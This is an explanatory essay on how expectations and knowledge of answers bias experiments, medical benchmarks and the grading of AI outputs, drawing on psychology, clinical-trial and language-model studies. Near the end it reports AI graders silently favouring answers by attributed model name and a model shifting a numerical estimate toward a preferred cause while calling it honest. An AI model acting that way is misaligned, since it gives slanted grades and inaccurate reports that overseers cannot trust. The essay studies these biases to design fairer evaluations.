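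Expectations affected animals as well. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment in which Rosenthal and Fode gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. They told six students that their rats had been bred to run mazes well, and the other six that their rats would be poor at it. The "bright" rats did better from the start, and some "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. In a second study with different students, the "bright" rats also learned better. Differences this large would arise by chance about once in 100 attempts for one study and twice in 100 for the other.

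The students with "bright" rats reported handling them more, and more gently, and Rosenthal tentatively suggested that this handling explained the effect of the students' expectations. If so, the rats learned better because they were treated better, not because they read an answer from their handlers as the horse Hans did. Someone who expects an AI model to fail may similarly spend less time on its prompts, and the model will then do worse even if nothing in the test reveals an answer.

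All the students wanted fast learners so they could finish and move on to the next experiment, but those who expected dull rats still got poor performance from them. When the researchers revealed the deception at the end of one study, students with "dull" rats were interested to hear how the others had been fooled, but said their own rat really was dull.

### Teachers and pupils

Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson then tried the same idea in a Californian elementary school. In May 1964, teachers gave their pupils a standard intelligence test, which the researchers had disguised as a new test that could predict a spurt in learning. In September the researchers casually gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the children as likely "spurters". They had picked the names using a table of random numbers.

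Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* reports how much each group's IQ scores rose over the year. The averages below for grades 3 to 6 combine the book's results for each grade.

| Grade | Named children | Average gain | Other children | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 |
| 3 to 6 | 46 | 8.8 | 160 | 7.8 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 |

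Nearly all the advantage came from 19 children in the first two grades. Rosenthal and Jacobson mention in a footnote a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools, where the named children had no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the named boys gained more than other boys and the named girls gained less than other girls, the opposite of the California result.

Later research supports a modest version of the claim. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of studies and concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils, but that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up. They considered it unclear whether expectations affect intelligence. In his chapter *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim puts most effect sizes from studies of ordinary classrooms between 0.10 and 0.20.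 He adds that small published studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, probably because small studies that find little are hard to publish.

Jussim and Harber also argue that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. Similarly, if a model does well on the questions its developers expected it to get right, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the developers gave it cues or predicted its performance accurately. Rosenthal's experiments can separate these explanations because he assigned the expectations at random.

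### An effect that depended on the experimenter

In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly out of a laboratory after a word puzzle containing words about old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students and tried to keep expectations from influencing it. They timed the walk with hidden infrared sensors instead of the stopwatch Bargh's team had used. The four experimenters did not know about the original study. Each participant took the puzzle out of a sealed envelope, because an experimenter who glanced at the sheet could tell which version it was. Students who had the old-age words took an average of 6.27 seconds to walk 9.75 metres and the others took 6.39, a difference that was not significant.

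In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited 50 students and 10 experimenters, and this time made sure the experimenters knew who had which words. In an hour-long briefing, they persuaded half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. They also told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to use a stopwatch as well.

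| What experimenters expected of the old-age words | Timing | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

In the sensor data, the words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. The stopwatch readings contain a separate error, observer bias. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded a gap of 0.63 seconds in the expected direction, but the sensors recorded no such gap. This error would have occurred even if the experimenters had not influenced anyone's walking.

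Each group had only five experimenters, so one or two brisk people could have affected the averages, although Doyen and colleagues found little sign that results depended on the individual experimenter. They concluded that the words and the expectation both played a part. According to Yong (2012), in *Primed by expectations*, Bargh replied that others had replicated the basic effect dozens of times. The psychologist Joshua Ackerman added that many priming studies use designs that make experimenter bias practically impossible.

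It is unclear whether Bargh's experimenters knew which participants had the old-age words. Yong writes that the one in the test room did, but Klein, Doyen and colleagues say in *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (2012) that the experimenters were reportedly blind. The second experiment therefore shows that expectations can help produce a slower walk, but not that they did so in Bargh's 1996 study.

Klein and colleagues examined 346 experiments from two leading psychology journals and found that most reports did not make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session. They often could not tell whether an experiment was double-blind, so they give no figure for how many were. Some researchers may have blinded their experimenters routinely and seen no need to mention it. Klein and colleagues want every report to state who the experimenters were, what they knew about the experiment and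 the participants, and what they could have expected. AI developers could keep the same record for everyone who writes or runs a task.

### Secrets that show in a story

Even in writing, knowing the answer to a question can affect how someone words it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested this with language models. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

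They used 15 words, which make 105 pairs. For each pair, they asked about both words and showed the stories in both orders, for 420 choices per model. In a second version, they told the writer to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

| Model | Right choices when told not to reveal the word | Right choices when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
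| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

None of the stories contained its secret word, but their subjects and settings hinted at it. When the word was "lighthouse", for example, the story was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Stronger instructions still left cues in the stories. When Opus had to avoid everything to do with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour. The reader now tended to pick the wrong story, so reversing its choices would usually give the right answer.

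Holtzman and West checked several other explanations. Some models prefer whichever story comes first, and showing both orders cancels this out. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did, which suggests that models aren't just recognising their own writing habits. In another test, one of the two stories came from a writer with no secret, and readers picked the story with the secret 60 to 80% of the time for the five models at the top of the table. When the writers produced short jokes, accuracy fell to about 50%, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

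The evidence is weaker for the last two models. A score below 50% can mean that the reader is misinterpreting a real cue, but DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when reading GPT-5.4's stories. The 420 choices are also weaker evidence than they seem because they reuse the same 15 stories. The top four models scored between 60 and 70% with ordinary nouns chosen at random. Five-paragraph essays revealed little, except for Llama's.

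Developers should still be cautious about giving a model the answer key and asking it to write questions. Holtzman and West did not train a model on the stories, but their readers found the cues without any examples. A learner with thousands of questions and answers would probably find more. The problem may also grow as the models that write the text improve. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but readers were right 84% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them.

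### Patients described in hindsight

Medical test cases have a similar problem, because people usually write them after the diagnosis is known. In a typical benchmark for AI diagnosticians, the model reads a short case, orders tests and names a disease. Developers base the case on hospital records, usually the discharge summary. If the model orders a test the patient never had, a second model, called a simulator, invents the result. The simulator has often seen the final diagnosis.

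Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much each of these steps reveals about the diagnosis, using 27,489 emergency admissions from the MIMIC-IV database. They had simulators generate laboratory results from the patient's history and diagnosis, and again from the history alone. A separate model, trained only on real laboratory results, then predicted the diagnosis from the simulated ones. Telling the simulator the diagnosis raised this model's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

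The simulators did make some patients more typical of their disease. Real patients sometimes have a normal result on a test that is usually abnormal in people with their condition. One simulator changed 61% of these normal results to the typical abnormal ones when it was given the history and the diagnosis, but only 39% when it was given just the patient's sex and main complaint. That comparison was exploratory, and it removes the history and the diagnosis together. For three other simulators, Zhu and colleagues also report the figure with the history but not the diagnosis. Removing the diagnosis lowered the figure by 2 to 3 percentage points, and removing the history as well lowered it by another 5 to 12. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the history, whose author already knew how the case had ended.

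The written case gave away much more than the simulator did. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models different versions of the same case and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the models read | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from records of the patient's arrival and earlier health | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

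The gap between the first two versions was 14 points, and 11 points when the researchers repeated the test on other patients from the same database. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not shrink the gap. To show why, the researchers invented an example in which a woman's arrival record says only that she feels weak, but the summary mentions black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen. Those details point to bleeding in the gut even without the diagnosis.

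A doctor could have learned both facts by talking to her. MIMIC-IV has no notes from those conversations, so hindsight may explain only part of the gap. Six models that could also order tests scored an average of 7 points higher with the summaries, but their ranking hardly changed. Such a benchmark may still be useful for comparing models, even though its scores overstate how well they would do with a patient who has just arrived.

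### Keep the answer away from the task

The most direct precaution is to have one person hold the answer and another write or run the task. If a model writes the task, the answer should not be in its prompt, since an instruction to keep it secret is not enough. With people, the separation has to cover their training too. Rosenthal had 14 experimenters run the photograph test and then hire and train two assistants each. Nobody told the assistants what ratings to expect, but the size of their bias correlated at 0.67 with that of the experimenter who trained them. So it is safer for the writers to work from a fixed brief written by someone who doesn't know the answers.

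Using question writers who don't know the answer takes more people, and some of their questions will be ambiguous or impossible to answer. Someone who knows the answer then has to reject those questions, and their choices can introduce a new cue. The developer should set the grounds for rejection in advance. It is also worth checking whether a reader can guess the answer from the wording alone.

When the answer will only emerge later, the developer can save the materials before anyone knows it. For medical benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues recommend building each case from what staff had recorded when the patient arrived, or at least reporting the score on such a version alongside the main one. Cases built this way contain less information. Their own reconstruction lacks the patient's account of the illness, and only about 60% of admissions had the arrival record it needs. Developers who collect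 new data also have to wait for the outcomes. If the answer is already known, it is too late to save the materials first, and the developer has to rely on separating people who know the answer from those who don't.

Automating delivery removes the experimenter's voice, face and improvised hints, because every subject gets the same words in the same way. Doyen and colleagues' sensors similarly removed the experimenter's influence on timing. But Klein and colleagues point out that someone still has to write the program, and that participants may work out from the materials what the researchers want (psychologists call such cues demand characteristics). They also worry that psychology's findings will hold only for people sitting at computers. An AI developer who sends fixed prompts from a script similarly learns little about how the model works with a person who asks follow-up questions, and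 the script will repeat any cue in the question itself every time.

When a developer has to use text written by someone who knew the answer, it is better to delete the revealing words than to replace them with a placeholder. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the benchmark-style summaries, and it identified the right group of diagnoses 49.1% of the time. Deleting the diagnosis words barely changed its accuracy (49.5%), but replacing each of them with a placeholder raised it to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders show how often and where the author named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases. The choice of method made little difference for the two language models they tested in this way.

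Deletion also removes information the model should have, such as a chronic illness diagnosed years earlier. It lowered the four language models' accuracy by 3 to 5 points on every version of the case. It also leaves most of the cue in place. After words about diagnoses, tests, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history were deleted together, the classifier was still right 49.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% from the main complaint alone. Deletion is worth doing when no other text is available, but the remaining text will still have been written in hindsight rather than when the patient arrived.

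### Vary what the writers expect

Rosenthal also suggested deliberately giving experimenters different expectations to measure the effect of those expectations, whereas the other precautions try to keep expectations out. This became the expectancy control design, which has four groups when applied to written medical cases. Each letter in the table stands for the percentage of cases in which the model reports the disease.

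| | Writer believes the patient has the disease | Writer believes the patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | A | B |
| Patient does not have it | C | D |

The effect of the truth is the average of A and B minus the average of C and D. The effect of the writer's belief is the average of A and C minus the average of B and D. If a model follows only the truth, A and B will be 100% and the others zero. If it follows only the writer's belief, A and C will be 100% and the others zero. When writers know the right answer, as they do in most datasets, only A and D exist, so both models get a perfect score.

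Doyen and colleagues' second experiment has this form. In the infrared timings, the old-age words slowed people by about 0.2 seconds on average, and an experimenter who expected slowness slowed them by about 0.7 seconds. The 0.2-second average doesn't describe every group, since the words made almost no difference with the other experimenters.

An earlier experiment is a stronger warning against relying on averages. Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966), in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, had 19 experimenters try to get 60 subjects to use the words "I" and "we" more often. They led some experimenters to expect success and others to expect failure, and led half of each group to want success and half not to. Experimenters succeeded if they both wanted and expected success, or if they neither wanted nor expected it, a pattern that comparing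 them by expectation alone would have missed.

The design needs cases in all four groups, and half of the writers have to believe something false. With people, this means deceiving them and explaining afterwards, and the deception may not work. In one study that found no expectancy effect, Rosenthal was unsure whether the experimenters had absorbed what they were supposed to expect. When experimenters had extra incentives or explicit instructions to get a certain result, their results tended slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because they resented the pressure or were trying to be honest.

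When the writer is a model, the developer only has to put a wrong answer in its prompt to test whether another model picks up on what the writer believes. Holtzman and West did something similar when they gave models a secret word and told them to concentrate on a different one. With Llama, readers could then identify the decoy 71% of the time and the secret only 51%, but with Sonnet the decoy did not draw attention away from the secret. The developer should therefore check that the wrong answer has changed the text before concluding that a model ignores what its writers believe.

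## Blind the people and models that grade

Labels for AI training can contain observer bias, as the stopwatch times did in the walking experiment by Doyen and colleagues. Even if a developer keeps every cue out of a task, the person grading the answers may still know which model wrote them or which result the developer hopes for. The developer can replace the grader's judgement with a measurement, such as the infrared sensors' timings in that experiment. If no such measurement exists, the developer has to hide anything that could sway the graders.

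### Replace the judgement with a measurement

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis by applying a standard scale to an X-ray. Patients from underserved groups tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Some people concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress, but the grades might also have missed something. Tradeoffs' *This algorithm can help docs better ID pain in Black patients* (2021) describes how Emma Pierson, David Cutler, Jure Leskovec and colleagues tried to find out which was true. They trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported instead of a radiologist's grade.

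The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between racial groups, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The model made its predictions from the X-rays alone, so part of the gap seems to have a physical cause that the scale leaves out. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggests that the usual grades miss some painful damage. A model trained to reproduce the grades would have missed the same damage. Blinding the radiologists would not have helped, because they would still have applied the same scale.

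Patients' reports also have problems. As Tradeoffs notes, pain is largely subjective. Two people with the same damage may score their pain differently, and one person's scores may vary from week to week. If these differences are random, the developer will only need more patients to get a clear result. Systematic differences do more harm. Suppose patients at one clinic have learned that only a high score gets them an appointment, and the clinic's X-ray machine leaves a recognisable mark on its images. A model could match the reports more closely by predicting more pain whenever it found the mark. To rule this out, a developer would have to check that the model can also tell which patients within a single clinic are in more pain.

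Patients' knowledge can also change what they report. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 12 trials that each randomly assigned patients to a blinded or a non-blinded part. In the trials of alternative medicine, patients reported a benefit 0.56 standard deviations larger when they knew which treatment they were getting. Similarly, a patient whose doctor has just called the X-ray alarming might report more pain, which would put the doctor's opinion back into the label. It is safer to ask about pain before anyone discusses the X-ray with the patient.

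Some outcomes need almost no judgement, such as death from any cause in medicine or whether a program runs. But many outcomes that look like measurements depend on somebody's decision. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) classes hospitalisation as objective, alongside death. Moustgaard and colleagues put readmission to hospital in a separate category, because a clinician decides whether to readmit the patient. The second view is safer for training labels, because a model that predicts readmission is partly predicting what doctors will do.

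### Two assessors for the same patients

Many outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed, need a judgement. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, measured how much that judgement changes when the assessor knows which treatment the patient had. They collected 21 randomised trials, with 4,391 patients, in which one assessor knew the treatment and another did not, and both judged the same yes-or-no outcome. In 13 of the trials, both assessors saw every patient.

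The researchers counted failures, such as wounds that had not healed. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. A trial's odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. For each trial, the researchers divided the non-blinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. Pooled across trials, this ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, meaning that treatments looked considerably better to assessors who knew which patients had received them.

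The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors did, especially among treated patients. In the treated groups, they recorded 421 failures and the blinded assessors recorded 649. In the control groups, the counts were 563 and 686.

Very few patients account for the bias in the results. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. In a typical trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the two estimates of the treatment's effect. A handful of disagreements can bias the result if they all favour the treated group, because they don't cancel out as evenly spread disagreements largely do. Developers often check labels by measuring how often graders agree, which can easily miss this bias. In a separate set of trials that used measurement scales, the largest bias occurred on a scale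 whose raters normally agree closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

The table shows the results for three types of outcome, with 95% intervals in brackets. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report the figure for scales in standard deviations. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, studied how long patients went before an event and compared hazard ratios, which are like odds ratios but use the rate at which the event occurs over time.

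| Type of outcome | Trials | Effect of the assessor knowing the treatment | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 36% |
| Score on a scale | 16 | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) | 68% |
| Time until an event | 7 | Hazard ratio multiplied by 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 27% |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable. The 68% looks largest partly because the treatments in those trials had small effects. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and 0.23 is 68% of that. The interval around the 68% runs from 14% to 230%.

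The 27% leaves out four trials in which the bias ran the other way. They compared a new oral form of a drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous form. Non-blinded assessors favoured the intravenous form, with a ratio of 1.33, perhaps because they trusted an infusion more than a pill. Pooling all 11 trials gives a ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.12, which is consistent with no bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reasonably considered it misleading to pool trials that differed so much, but anyone who quotes the 27% should mention the other four.

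The retinitis trials suggest that assessors lean towards whatever they expect to work, which is usually but not always the new treatment. This makes the bias hard to correct afterwards. A correction that assumed the usual direction would have made those four results worse. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review, states that no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias.

The comparison between assessors is also imperfect, because in each of the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the two assessors might have differed in something besides blinding. For example, one might have been a nurse and the other a doctor, or one might have looked at the wound and the other at a photograph of it. The results did not clearly depend on these differences. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also warn against relying on the best-known single case, a trial of plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis. Neurologists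 who knew which patients had been treated found a significant effect that the blinded neurologists did not, but only at some time points and for only one of the trial's two treatments.

### What a ratio of 0.71 does to a result

Later searches through 2024 brought the total to 66 trials with both kinds of assessor, covering 9,451 patients. The 43 trials with usable results give a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.92. Estimating the missing results for the other 23 changed this little. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier reviews in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* and found nearly the same ratio for subjective outcomes, 0.69. They rated the certainty of that evidence as high.

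To illustrate a ratio of odds ratios, suppose 40% of the patients in a control group have a bad outcome and a blinded assessor finds an odds ratio of 0.80 for the treatment.

| Step | Blinded assessor | Non-blinded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in the control group | 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Odds ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.568 |
| Odds in the treated group | 0.667 × 0.80 = 0.533 | 0.667 × 0.568 = 0.379 |
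| Rate in the treated group | 0.533 ÷ 1.533 = 34.8% | 0.379 ÷ 1.379 = 27.5% |
| Apparent benefit | 5.2 points | 12.5 points |

The treatment appears more than twice as good as it is. If it did nothing, the non-blinded assessor would still report a rate of 32.1% in the treated group, an apparent benefit of 8 points. The average is uncertain, and across its interval the treated rate in the first example would range from 22.7% to 32.9%.

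The example assumes that the non-blinded assessor judges the control group correctly. In the 21 trials, non-blinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures in control groups as well. The same reduction here would lower the control rate to 32.8% and the treated rate to 21.7%. The apparent benefit would be 11 points, so the conclusion about the treatment would hardly change, but both groups would contain wrong labels.

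That second error matters more in AI training than in a trial, because a trial's result depends only on the difference between the groups, while a model learns from each label. In the first example, the non-blinded assessor records 73 fewer bad outcomes for every 1,000 treated patients. If the model's input shows who had the treatment, the model can predict these errors and gains by copying them.

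### Why comparisons between trials disagree

Moustgaard and colleagues expected to confirm that blinding matters, but their results did not confirm it. They used meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials of similar treatments, and each one they used included both blinded trials and trials that were unblinded or unclear about blinding. The researchers compared the two groups within each meta-analysis and then averaged the differences.

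The dataset contained 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials, but only 46 meta-analyses, with 397 trials, covered the blinding of assessors of subjective outcomes. Their ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. If knowing which treatment patients received had distorted assessors' judgements, the ratio should have fallen further below 1 as outcomes became more subjective. It rose instead, from 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement to 1.05 for a moderate amount and 1.10 for the most, although all three figures are imprecise.

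The interval from these trials excludes 0.71, so the two kinds of study do give different averages. But the interval around 0.71 extends to 0.92, so both intervals are compatible with an average exaggeration of about 10%.

The two kinds of study may give different results partly because they measure different things. Comparing two assessors of the same patient, one blinded and one not, shows whether knowing the treatment changes the judgement. Comparing separate trials shows whether non-blinded trials end up with larger effects, but those trials may also differ from blinded ones in many other ways. For example, a trial that admits a wide range of patients and lets them take the treatment as they please will tend to find a smaller benefit. If such trials also blind their assessors less often, the smaller benefit could hide the assessors' exaggeration. Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility,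 but they expect most other differences to make blinding look more important than it is, because non-blinded trials tend to have other weaknesses, such as letting staff foresee which treatment the next patient will get.

Mistakes about who was blind would also push the ratio towards 1. If a published report did not mention blinding or a placebo, the researchers usually had to class the trial as non-blinded. They wrote to 54 trial teams to ask, and 28 replied. Some assessors who began a trial blind probably worked out the treatment later. The choice of meta-analyses matters too. In fields where everyone considers blinding essential, all the trials may be blinded, which leaves nothing to compare, and these could be the fields where blinding makes the most difference.

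Trials with two assessors per patient are rare and may not be typical. Of the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, 15 tested surgery or another procedure. Researchers may also be more likely to pay for a second, blinded assessor when they already suspect the first of bias. There is good evidence that knowing the treatment can considerably change an assessor's judgement, but it is less clear how often this happens in ordinary trials.

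Pitre and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence from 47 studies. For yes-or-no outcomes and the blinding of assessors, they found:

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessors within a trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

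The last row comes from a single study, with the same number of meta-analyses and trials as the analysis by Moustgaard and colleagues. Without it, the two approaches roughly agree. Pitre and colleagues concluded that trials with non-blinded assessors probably overestimate benefits modestly, and that readers should be cautious about them. They add that even if most non-blinded trials give the right answer, nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones won't, so it makes sense to treat them all as risky. Moustgaard and colleagues also recommend that researchers keep blinding where they can, at least until someone has repeated their study.

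The trials with two assessors are the better guide for grading AI outputs. A developer wants to know whether the same answer would get a different grade if the grader knew who wrote it, and those trials test this. The developer can also test it directly, at little cost, by sending the same sample of answers to two groups of graders and telling only one group where the answers came from.

### AI graders and the names on the answers

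Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran a similar test on AI graders. They gave each grader a file of ten questions with four answers to each and told it to pick the best ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but a column in the file randomly attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. A grader that ignored the names would pick answers labeled with each name about 25% of the time.

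The three graders were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.4, and an agent running Qwen3.6-Max. Each graded 250 files of everyday requests and 250 files of undergraduate mathematical proofs. All three favoured answers labelled with the names of the more capable models. On the proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. It picked answers labelled as coming from the two smaller models in the other 37%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

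The Claude and GPT graders also showed some favouritism towards their own companies' models. Claude Code favoured Anthropic's models on both sets of questions. Codex preferred GPT-4o to Claude Opus 3 on everyday requests, but picked the two equally often on proofs. To test whether graders believed their own company's model was better, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate the named models. Claude Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3 at everyday requests, even though it had picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 more often. Company loyalty can't explain everything either, because the Qwen grader also favoured Anthropic's models and none of the answers carried a Qwen name.

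Another model checked the visible text of the graders' messages from all 1,500 runs and found none that mentioned possible bias or gave a name as a reason for a choice. Betley and colleagues did not check the graders' private reasoning or the commands they ran, which may contain signs of the bias. Still, a developer cannot rely on a grader's explanation to show that it judged the answers on their merits.

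This comparison is cleaner than most of the medical ones because the names were the only systematic difference between the answers. It may also show the effect near its largest. Four answers by one model to a simple request are often about equally good, so a name can determine which one the grader picks. The name may matter less when one answer is plainly wrong.

The researchers then tried two instructions on the everyday requests. Telling the grader to load only the columns appropriate for a fair and objective assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling it to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. The second instruction kept the names out of the grader's input, while the first left the grader to decide what was fair. A developer who controls the file can delete the names column instead of relying on an instruction.

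Another experiment in the same paper suggests hiding the consequences of a grade from the grader. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would trigger a donation to a bad cause. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was good. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised the figure down several times and settled on 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described its figures as honest. A grader could be swayed in the same way if told that a failing grade will delay a medical product or send a model back for retraining.

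### What to hide from graders

Someone who will not grade should prepare the materials. This person replaces the models' names with random codes and removes the version or experimental condition, any earlier scores, and any hint of the result the developer wants. They also shuffle the answers into a random order and keep the key that links codes to names private until the grades are final.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also blinded the people who scored how subjective each trial's outcome was for their review. A scorer who knew how far the blinded and non-blinded assessors had disagreed might have chosen a score to match the disagreement. The team therefore blanked out every comparison between the two kinds of assessor in copies of the trial reports, and most of the scoring took place at a different location from the rest of the team.

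Sometimes the material being graded reveals what the blinding was meant to hide. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed a ceramic material that only treated patients had received. A model's typical wording can identify it in the same way, so a developer also needs to check whether the blinding worked, for example by asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer.

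Whether to hide the expected answer depends on where it came from. If the answer is the ground truth, such as the output of a program that someone has run, a grader who sees it will make fewer mistakes. If it is an expert's opinion, a grader who sees it is likely to reward agreement with the expert, and the labels will then contain the expert's predictable errors as well as the grader's own.

### Record a judgement before revealing the context

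Graders sometimes need information that could sway them. A doctor who labels a scan may have to know the patient's history, and a grader of medical advice may want to see what a specialist recommended. Forensic examiners handle this problem with a procedure called sequential unmasking. An examiner interprets the DNA from a crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise the profile could influence how the examiner reads a faint or ambiguous mark.

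A grader can work in the same order, first scoring the answer from the question alone and saving the score. The software then reveals the specialist's recommendation, and the grader may change the score but has to give a reason. The developer keeps both scores. If the second scores are much closer to the specialist's opinion than the first, the graders have either learned something from it or deferred to it. Their reasons may help to tell which, but auditors should not take them at face value, as the AI graders' silence about names shows. Checking a sample against the ground truth is better where possible.

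The developer should also set the grading criteria before anyone sees an answer. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, it tended to choose the one it had rated more highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and its choices. Giving it a clock, whose last digits could serve as a random number, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, and the model often read the clock before deciding which digits would stand for which activity. With a simulated coin the correlation fell to 0.14, possibly because there is an obvious rule that heads means the first option. A grader who decides what counts as a serious error after reading the answers can similarly choose criteria that favor a preferred answer. Written criteria, with examples of each score, remove most of that freedom.

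Some judgements also influence each other. A grader who has just found a factual mistake may mark the same answer down for clarity, and one who enjoyed the writing may overlook the mistake. Using separate graders for accuracy and clarity avoids this, provided that neither sees the other's score. With AI graders, the developer can ask for each judgement in a new conversation. Every answer then needs several readings, so it makes sense to start by separating the judgements a grader could most easily confuse. Separating them doesn't remove errors that the graders share, which are a particular problem when the graders are copies of one model.

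Hiding the treatment from assessors has stronger evidence behind it than any of these steps. The trials compared assessors who knew the treatment with assessors who did not, and did not test the order in which graders receive information or how many questions each one should answer. The reasons to take the extra steps anyway are that they apply the same principle and are easy to undo if they don't help.

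### Report who knew what

Researchers who study blinding have trouble finding out who was blinded in a trial. Moustgaard and colleagues note that "double blind" is ambiguous because authors use it for different combinations of patients, staff and assessors. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials in four leading medical journals. In 152 of them, at least some of the patients, staff or doctors knew the treatment. Blinded assessors are especially useful in such trials, but as the title indicates, few trials used them and the reports were often unclear.

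A paper may report that assessors were blind without explaining how the researchers kept them that way. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, of which 18 relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind, but five did not describe how they maintained the blinding, so readers can't judge whether their methods would have worked.

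Two checklists for medical prediction models cover blinding. Authors use TRIPOD+AI to report any steps they took to blind the people who assessed the outcome. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI also consider whether what those people knew could have biased the study. Both checklists are about people who label patients, so a developer who uses AI graders has to extend them by reporting which model graded, its full prompt and every column of the file it could open.

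A short table can replace the word "blind". This one describes an imaginary comparison of two models that answer medical questions.

| Person or model | Knew which model wrote the answer? | Knew the specialist's opinion? | Knew what result the developer hoped for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the questions | No | No | No |
| Preparer of the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader of accuracy | No | Only after saving a first score | No |
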